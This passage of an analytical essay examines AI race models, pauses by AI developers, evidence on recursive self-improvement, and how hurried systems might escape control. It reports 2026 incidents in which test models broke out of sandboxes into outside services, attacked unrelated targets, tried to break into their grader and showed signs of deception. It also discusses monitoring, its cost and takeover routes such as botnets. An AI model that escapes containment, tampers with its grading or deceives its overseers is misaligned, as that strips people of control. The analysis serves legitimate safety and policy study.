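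A wide gap may also be less safe than gap/e implies. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time and finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In that model, states decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. A moderately hostile lagging state uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader, but a bitterly hostile one may have less reason to wait. So the result that a clear lead makes a race safe is best applied only to rivals who could tolerate losing.

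### A disaster so large that it makes no difference

One might expect that a big enough danger would frighten everyone into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two sides are racing to deploy AGI. The AGI is worth V to the side that deploys it first, deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both sides suffer a loss of D. In the simplest case, the side that comes second gets nothing from a safe AGI. The two choices are then worth

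deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. With V = 100, I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, deploying first is worth −10 and waiting is worth −50, so each side would rather deploy, although it expects to lose by doing so. If the disaster is twice as bad, the values are −60 and −100, and deploying first is still better by 40.

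In this example, a side will rush to deploy any AGI worth more than I/π, which is 20. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the AGI is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end to 220 but leaves the lower end at 20, so a worse disaster widens the range in which a side deploys against its own interest.

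Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that does not strike first can expect to avoid a nuclear war, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In Tan's AGI race, holding back protects nobody, because the rival deploys anyway.

If one side thinks it is more careful than its rival, the size of the disaster matters again, but now a larger disaster gives that side more reason to hurry. Tan shows that such a side gains an extra D × (its own chance of safety − the rival's) by going first. With the same numbers, a side that puts its own chance of safety at 60% and its rival's at 50% gains another 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the side would go first even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. By the same formula, a side that thought its rival more careful would have a reason to wait.

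The result depends heavily on what the rival does. In the example, if both sides held back, each would get about 0, which is better than the −10 from deploying. A side that could count on its rival to wait would wait too. Tan discusses a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly finds that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the paper models the choice before a race has started, whereas in a race already under way each side has to take its rival's acceleration as given. That assumption is plausible for some races, but the result depends mostly on it, and Tan asserts it more than argues for it.

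The other essential assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the side that came second were guaranteed a quarter of V, the point at which the sides start to rush would double from 20 to 40, and with an equal split neither side would rush.

### When danger makes firms slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote the paper in September, after Amodei and other executives called for pacing frontier AI, and asked when profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help.

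In this model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety research advances on its own at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen unless the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Once it is ahead, a disaster can happen at any time, and a wider gap never makes one less likely and usually makes it more likely. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves, and its own progress affects its profits more than its rival's does.

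A firm that races always develops at top speed. Two firms that pace stay level with safety research. If one is ahead, the other hurries to catch up, and the leader may wait. Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the danger compares with two thresholds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing instead of pacing adds 40 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's profits, and that a racing rival takes 30 points away. If both race, each gains 10 points. When the risk of disaster from racing is below 10% a year, both firms prefer a race to a joint slowdown, so they race. When it is above 40% a year, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival never does, so racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium. Between 10% and 40%, either a race or a joint slowdown can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

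The middle range is as wide as the damage a racing rival does, which is 30 points in this example. The more two firms take each other's customers, the wider the range in which both can be stuck in a race that neither wants. Even a small loss from slowing alone can make a firm race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it paces until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races at once, and this 1.5% difference is enough to make it race.

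Faster safety research lowers both thresholds and makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep level with it give up less growth. If safety research is already far behind, the leader may race forever even where pacing would have been possible from a better start, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys its model, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can secretly speed up and build a lead that its rival cannot quickly undo. If the danger is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the invented numbers above, and assuming that firms discount future profits at 30% a year and that safety research moves at half of top speed, their formula allows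 a delay of about four months when the risk is 12% a year and about ten months when it is 15%. Developers could plausibly hold back unreleased models for about that long, so it matters whether they do so for two months or six. Fudenberg and Koh note that outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models could shorten or remove the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, instead assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. When the firms get only very unreliable information about each other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium when trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is rational, is low. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

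### Why the two results differ

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Tan makes the disaster larger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely. In Tan's example, making AGI less reliable would also delay deployment a little. If its chance of being safe fell from 50% to 25%, a side would start to rush at a value of 40 instead of 20, but only because the prize would be less certain.

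The size of the disaster matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, but note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. The size of the disaster also matters in the 2013 model, where enmity is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. If the disaster becomes twice as bad, enmity halves. With a gap of 0.2, a fall in enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%.

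The disaster cancels out only if holding back does nothing to prevent it. Tan assumes this, because the rival in Tan's model will deploy straight away and its AGI will be exactly as safe as the leader's. In the 2013 model, a laggard that wants to overtake has to build a less safe AI, so the chance of disaster depends on its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced AI, so a leader that stops reduces it at once, and its rival can respond by slowing down. Coming second is also less bad in their model, because the laggard keeps earning money and can catch up.

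Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits a long series of releases in which companies can pause and start again. Tan's better fits the last weeks of a race, if one launch is about to decide it. The same rivals could move from the first situation to the second, so restraint early in a race is weak evidence of restraint at the end.

### Placing a real race

The most important quantity is the gap as a fraction of the time full precautions would take. An outside judge who has estimated the gap in months can ask safety researchers how long they would need before they trusted the next system. If full precautions would take a year, the 2013 model gives the following results for the gaps in the earlier worked example.

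| Leader's gap | Share of full precautions at enmity 1 | Share at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (after a theft) | 8% | 17% |
| 3 months | 25% | 50% |
| 6.5 months | 54% | 100% |
| 11 months | 92% | 100% |

People will give very different answers to "how long would you need?", and much of the disagreement about whether racing is safe is about this number. Someone who thinks that controlling superintelligence will take ten years of research should divide every figure under 100% by ten and recalculate the others. Even an 11-month lead then allows only 9% of full precautions at an enmity of 1. The share of precautions equals the chance of a safe outcome only if an AI built with no precautions would certainly cause a disaster.

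A side's enmity can be estimated from what it would accept to avoid losing. It should be fairly low for a company, which can survive coming second, and near 1 for a government that believes a rival's victory would end its independence. By that test, US chip sales to China suggest that Washington's enmity is well below 1.

Decisiveness is hardest to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the competitors are about the way forward. Confident forecasts of when a project will finish, or a technology that mostly improves on an existing one, are signs of high decisiveness. Frequent changes of leader among the American companies could mean that luck matters a lot, or only that the companies are close together, and these explanations have opposite implications for safety.

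It is easier to see whether one side's restraint leads to another's, at least after the fact. If a company announces a slowdown, an observer can check whether its rivals' releases and training runs also slow over the next few months, and whether the company then returns to its old speed. Altman's statement that slowing down harmed OpenAI suggests that some competitors did not slow as much. Restraint would be easier to confirm and copy if outside evaluators had access to unreleased models.

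Direct signs of lost safety include shorter testing periods and abandoned promises, but firms also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to the race, such as carelessness or disbelief in the danger. Comparing how long a developer tests with how far ahead it is can separate these causes. If it tests for less time whenever a competitor gets close, and for longer when it is well ahead, the race is probably responsible. If its testing is equally limited however close its competitors are, ending the race would not make it more careful.

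## Judging whether hurried systems could escape control

In race models, skipping a precaution directly raises the chance of disaster, but in a real laboratory a shortcut would lead to AI takeover only through several steps. A developer would cut its testing time and use a system inside the company before finishing the checks. That system would help train the next one. One of the systems would be misaligned without anyone noticing, and would gain power that people could not take back. A race makes some of these steps much more likely but hardly affects others.

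### From a shortcut to a takeover

Haste affects testing first because testing takes time. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that a test measures behaviour only in the situations that the evaluators chose. Finding more faults means trying more situations, which can take weeks that a developer with a close rival may not have. But extra time helps only if the evaluators know what to look for.

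The second step, use by a company's own employees, happens out of public view. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off test environments, use by employees, and release to customers, with a safety review before each new stage. Once employees can use a model, they may let it reach the wider internet, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A company that cancels a release can still use the model this way. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk, Exame reports. A race adds pressure to hurry this step because the newest model is also the company's best research tool, so any delay slows work on its successor.

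The third step is already under way. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, though none could yet design a successor alone. By September, its chief executive thought that this had made AI advance drastically faster since the summer (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A misaligned system that writes training code or judges training results can pass its faults on to the next system, as Agent-4 does in the scenario *AI 2027*. Even if the system behaves well, people understand less of what they have built. A company without rivals would also automate research, because it saves money, so a race mainly changes how much of the work people still check.

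Racing is only part of the reason why misalignment might go unnoticed. Developers can have one model monitor another's reasoning and actions, which works best when a system that is about to cheat writes that down in its reasoning. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and that would be true even without a rival. But monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, by OpenAI's estimate as reported in 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut it. Haste also affects how people respond to ambiguous warnings. In the scenario *AI 2027*, safety researchers notice warning signs, but the committee overrules them.

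Whether people could take back control depends mostly on what the system can do and what it is connected to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Switching off the original system would then achieve little. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems that can copy themselves could come to far outnumber people. A race adds to the danger if governments give AI systems authority over weapons to keep up, and Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground may be the most tempted to do this.

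Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid leap in AI ability needed for a decisive advantage would also make control hardest. In their view, a state that races for such an advantage is therefore hoping for the conditions in which it is most likely to lose control. They take no position on how likely that is.

### What test systems did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual guardrails because it expected them to stay inside the test environment. Amodei, linking to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them.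 He says some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Anthropic also disclosed three break-ins during its own safety tests that month, 刘 reports. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test, with signs of possible deception. This report carries extra weight because the institute does not sell AI models. By October, Anthropic had said that its Claude models also took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, this led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems.

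In a second OpenAI incident, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. IANS gives the date as 2 September, but 20 September fits better because training resumed on 1 October after a pause that IT之家 reports lasted 11 days. OpenAI says its monitor, another AI model, caught the incident (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*).

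The incidents are good evidence for parts of the chain. Systems from two leading developers acted against their instructions, and environments that the developers trusted failed to contain them. But no system kept power that people could not take back, so these were losses of control only in the smaller sense. They also happened during testing or training, before any customer could use the models, so cancelling a release would not have prevented them.

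The incidents are weaker evidence that racing was to blame. OpenAI could have mistakenly trusted its test environment even without a competitor. But California sued the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who accused OpenAI of putting rapid development before safety and called the July break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the count depends on what the state regards as an incident.

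OpenAI's later checks suggest that a hurried developer could miss weaknesses in its own systems. The company used a great deal of computing power to have AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still had limited internet access, Business Standard reports. Before that search, the environments had looked safer than they were. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It has also built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that blocks every model if the system itself fails.

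### Signs of pressure and restraint

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy dropped its earlier pledge to pause, the clearest sign of pressure on a developer's written rules. In June the company suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI development, but said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls a promise that depends on every rival "a pledge that never has to be kept".

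Investors also add pressure. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing faster, and their complaints surfaced as OpenAI announced a pause in training.

Alexandr Wang of Meta, who in 2025 urged Trump to win "the AI War", warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of AI if the industry stayed on its "default path". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

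Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back that year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

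| What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reward-based training of its newest models, August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | The July break-in and Astra's hacking ability | 刘 |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | IT之家 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | More time to meet safety standards | Exame |
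| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | Better protection of the weights and better alignment | Lotz |

Both OpenAI training pauses came after something had gone visibly wrong. They show that a developer in a close race will stop after an embarrassing failure, but not that it would stop over the faint or disputed warning signs that a well-hidden misaligned system would produce. Anthropic's delay is more useful evidence here because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

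Outsiders cannot easily confirm that delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural break between two training runs. There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing appeared a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic did not invent the delay for the headlines.

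Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but then delayed a major training run, so its written rules were a poor guide to its behaviour. Someone judging a developer should give more weight to what it has held back, and to what it was doing at the time, than to what it promises in its policy.

### Low ratings and early catches

Some people think misalignment is unlikely, or that developers will catch it in time. Developers rate the current risk from their systems as low. The September incident supports them, since a monitor noticed the problem and OpenAI stopped the training. Even thezvi, a strong critic, concedes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems.

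In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the risks can be "very small" with the right choices. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it or how the company would find out that it was wrong.

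The low ratings describe current systems, which have limited abilities, but the danger of takeover comes from future ones. Amodei's warning about the internet depends on this difference, because he imagines a group of agents that is more capable than the one in July but no more misaligned. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15–25%. If this second-hand report is right, one person can consistently believe that the risk is low today but high in the future.

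The developers' other statements also weaken the case for relying on early detection. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment while it trains and tests models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes rigorous safety arguments, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. According to Exame, unnamed employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were both more capable and harder to control in internal tests. The employees may have been describing only a few models, but their account fits OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

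We can reasonably conclude that misaligned behaviour is common enough to expect more of it, and that developers can catch the current kind at least some of the time. We don't know how often they would catch it in a system much more capable than its monitors, and we can infer little about that from good results now.

### Takeover without a race

A much more pessimistic view is that AI would take over no matter who built superintelligence or whether they hurried. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a patient developer would fail just as surely, only later. According to Common Dreams, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban the development of superintelligent systems. Such a ban makes most sense if care alone would not prevent a takeover.

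OpenAI's leaders accept part of this argument. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand (InfoCom). This danger comes from the system's abilities rather than from skipped tests. Altman and Brockman propose common safety standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as trust in safety methods grows, and OpenAI thinks society should decide how far superintelligence should go.

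No 2026 incident can settle the question, since none involved anything close to superintelligence. The disagreement is mainly about how much research it would take to control such a system, and whether that research can succeed at all. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

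The chance of takeover is roughly the chance that a system is misaligned, times the chance that nobody notices in time if it is, times the chance that people then cannot take its power back. The figures below are invented and apply only to races that get as far as building such a system.

| View of the control problem | In a race | Without a race | Added by the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 10% × 20% × 25% = 0.5% | 10% × 10% × 25% = 0.25% | 0.25 points |
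| Hard but solvable | 50% × 60% × 50% = 15% | 40% × 25% × 40% = 4% | 11 points |
| Nearly impossible | 90% × 90% × 90% = 73% | 90% × 85% × 90% = 69% | 4 points |

Racing adds the most danger when control is hard but solvable, because that is when extra time is most likely to prevent a takeover. Someone who holds the pessimistic view should expect most races to end in takeover, but should not attribute most of that risk to haste. On that view, a race does harm mainly by making people less willing to leave the system unbuilt.

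Developers evidently believe it matters who builds superintelligence, since this is how they justify competing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which things go well 80% of the time when a careful company moves fast, but only 60% of the time when anyone else does, so a careful company that stops alone makes the world less safe. The arithmetic is right, but any company that considers itself careful can make this argument, which can keep all of them racing. The argument also assumes that the careful company does not speed up the others, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

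### Spending the lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can slow down without necessarily losing its lead, and in the race models it does so if that lead is long enough compared with the dangers it fears. Amodei thinks a leader can also influence its rivals' safety practices. When a new employee chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

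Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. After Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise. But OpenAI was also under political pressure and had accepted independent assessments in an agreement with the White House. thezvi says that neither company is giving the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

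The American lead may still be too short. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company acting alone can therefore spend a few months on safety, and all the American companies together could spend up to a year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so by his own figures an American slowdown would at best provide the minimum he wants. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies and leaves room for reasonable precautions.

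Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. If AI systems can make safety research ten times as fast, a developer could do five years of work in a six-month lead. But the developer would have to trust the AI systems doing the research, and the purpose of the research is to find out whether it can.

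A delay can also gain much less time than its length suggests. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. During the delay, the company can continue other research and improve its methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" and, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), accepts that continuing smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

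Lifland is more impressed by Anthropic's other measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. He estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The rule applies to the step where AI helps train AI, which may be why a 14-day wait slows progress more than a six-week delay does. It has a loophole, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts.

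So a pause may be better judged by what people did with it. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. The security work also protects its lead against theft. There is less to show so far for alignment, which is harder to measure. The outside evaluators may help. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January, and doing so with a rival close behind would be encouraging.

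## Judging whether a lead would be decisive and who would hold the power

A developer that keeps control of a very capable AI still has rivals a few months behind it. In most industries that lead would be a modest advantage, because competitors would soon sell something similar. The developer is likely to dominate only if it can use those months to make its lead permanent.

### The argument for a decisive lead

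Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that whether a lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI improves. Competing technology projects are usually months or a few years apart. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project would complete that transition before the second had begun it. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

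Katzke and Futerman show what the case for racing assumes by quoting Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim about advanced AI that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They also quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving the United States without an equal.

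Neither quotation explains how a lead of a few months would become dominance. Katzke and Futerman's two conditions, a very fast leap in military capability and a way past nuclear deterrence, are hard to meet. The leap would have to make the leader stronger than any coalition of armies and AI systems its rivals could assemble. In theory a leader could instead pull ahead over many years, but its rivals would see dominance coming and interfere. Slow gains also tend to spread to other countries. If AI spreads as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, a country may gain more from using it widely than from building it first.

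### How growth changes the value of a lead

Suppose the laggard follows the same path as the leader, four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the laggard.

If AI speeds up its own improvement, a simple formula for capability is 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula can describe only the approach to T. The leader's capability divided by the laggard's is then

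1 + gap / time left before T

A year before T, a four-month lead makes the leader 1 + 4/12, or about 1.3, times as capable as the laggard. A month before T, the same lead makes it 5 times as capable. The table also covers a laggard that has stolen the leader's newest model and is only one month behind.

| Time left before T | Steady doubling, 4-month gap | Self-feeding growth, 4-month gap | Self-feeding growth, 1-month gap |
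|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 week | 2 | 18 | 5 |

Early on, self-feeding growth produces a smaller lead than steady doubling, so a government that compares only today's scores could relax too soon. The time each doubling takes is a better sign. With 12 months left under self-feeding growth, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks.

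Growth can also slow down. If capability rises with the square of time, a four-month lead makes the leader 2.25 times as capable after one year, but only 1.2 times after four years.

Even if growth feeds on itself, the laggard reaches any given level of capability four months after the leader, so the leader has about four months to use its advantage or stop its rival from catching up. The leader also has to turn capability into power, since an AI that is five times as good at research does not give its owner an army five times as strong.

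### Whether AI research feeds on itself strongly enough

AI building better AI is often called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid using the term technically because people define it in so many ways. They instead ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

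In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the rate by exactly 1%, growth is steady, and if by less, growth slows. The 1/(T − t) formula corresponds to a 2% increase, assuming capability rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the corresponding increase is well below 1%, because new ideas become harder to find. Automating all AI research would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

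Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for AI self-improvement to sustain itself, each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that tripling effort triples efficiency. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score, and those seven points would have to triple research effort again.

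The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

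The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so the estimated 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The laboratories could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

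An acceleration could also stop partway. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power for that process to almost nothing, training would become only about twice as efficient. Some new algorithms also help only when developers use more computing power, so better ideas alone might not be enough to sustain the acceleration.

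Progress may also speed up only in narrow areas. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, and expect the fastest gains in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. The leader might then become extremely good at attacking computer networks but only slightly better at building submarines.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from the wider economy, where growth pays for more research. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. That would change the world enormously, but six years is a long time compared with a four-month lead. Under the 1/(T − t) formula, the leader would be only 6% more capable than the laggard at the start of those six years.

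### What the laboratories' own records show

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic had been improving its AI about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version.

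Anthropic has promised extra safeguards once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* puts METR's more exact estimate of the overall speed-up at 1.9 times. If 80% of the gain came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is just short of Anthropic's threshold, and the gap is well within the margin of error. METR was confident that greater use of training compute did not explain the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own.

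In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stresses another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away.

That extrapolation goes further than the data. Rodriguez describes a line of test scores that became about twice as steep in October 2025. On an index like Epoch's, a straight line means that capability doubles at a steady rate, and a line twice as steep means that each doubling takes half as long. If capability had been doubling every four months, it would now double every two, and a four-month lead would mean four times the capability instead of twice. Self-feeding growth strong enough to produce an explosion would keep making the line steeper. One change of slope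 is consistent with such growth, but also with a single large gain from adopting coding agents. A further doubling of speed during 2027, with no matching jump in computing power, would be much stronger evidence of self-feeding growth.

*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that the doubling of overall progress in METR's figure must have taken far more than a doubling of research work, because AI speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips or data. Linch considers this alarming, but it also implies that the next doubling of progress will take a still larger increase in research work, which is a reason to expect the feedback loop to be weaker than it looks.

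OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. That is a large share, but someone who believed that agents had made the team several times as productive would probably give up more.

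People still limit how fast the loop can run. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has found human code review to be its new bottleneck. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process could run at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly.

Replacing human AI researchers with AI could bring large gains. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions. Anthropic says AI already completes 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision. AI is also starting to speed up AI research at other companies, which makes it less likely that one company will pull far ahead of the rest. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, Google co-founder Sergey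 Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement.

The evidence up to late 2026 therefore shows that the feedback loop has become strong enough to matter, but not that it sustains itself. Someone judging a race now should treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and give more weight to changes in the speed of progress than to the leader's position on any one test.

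### Getting past nuclear weapons

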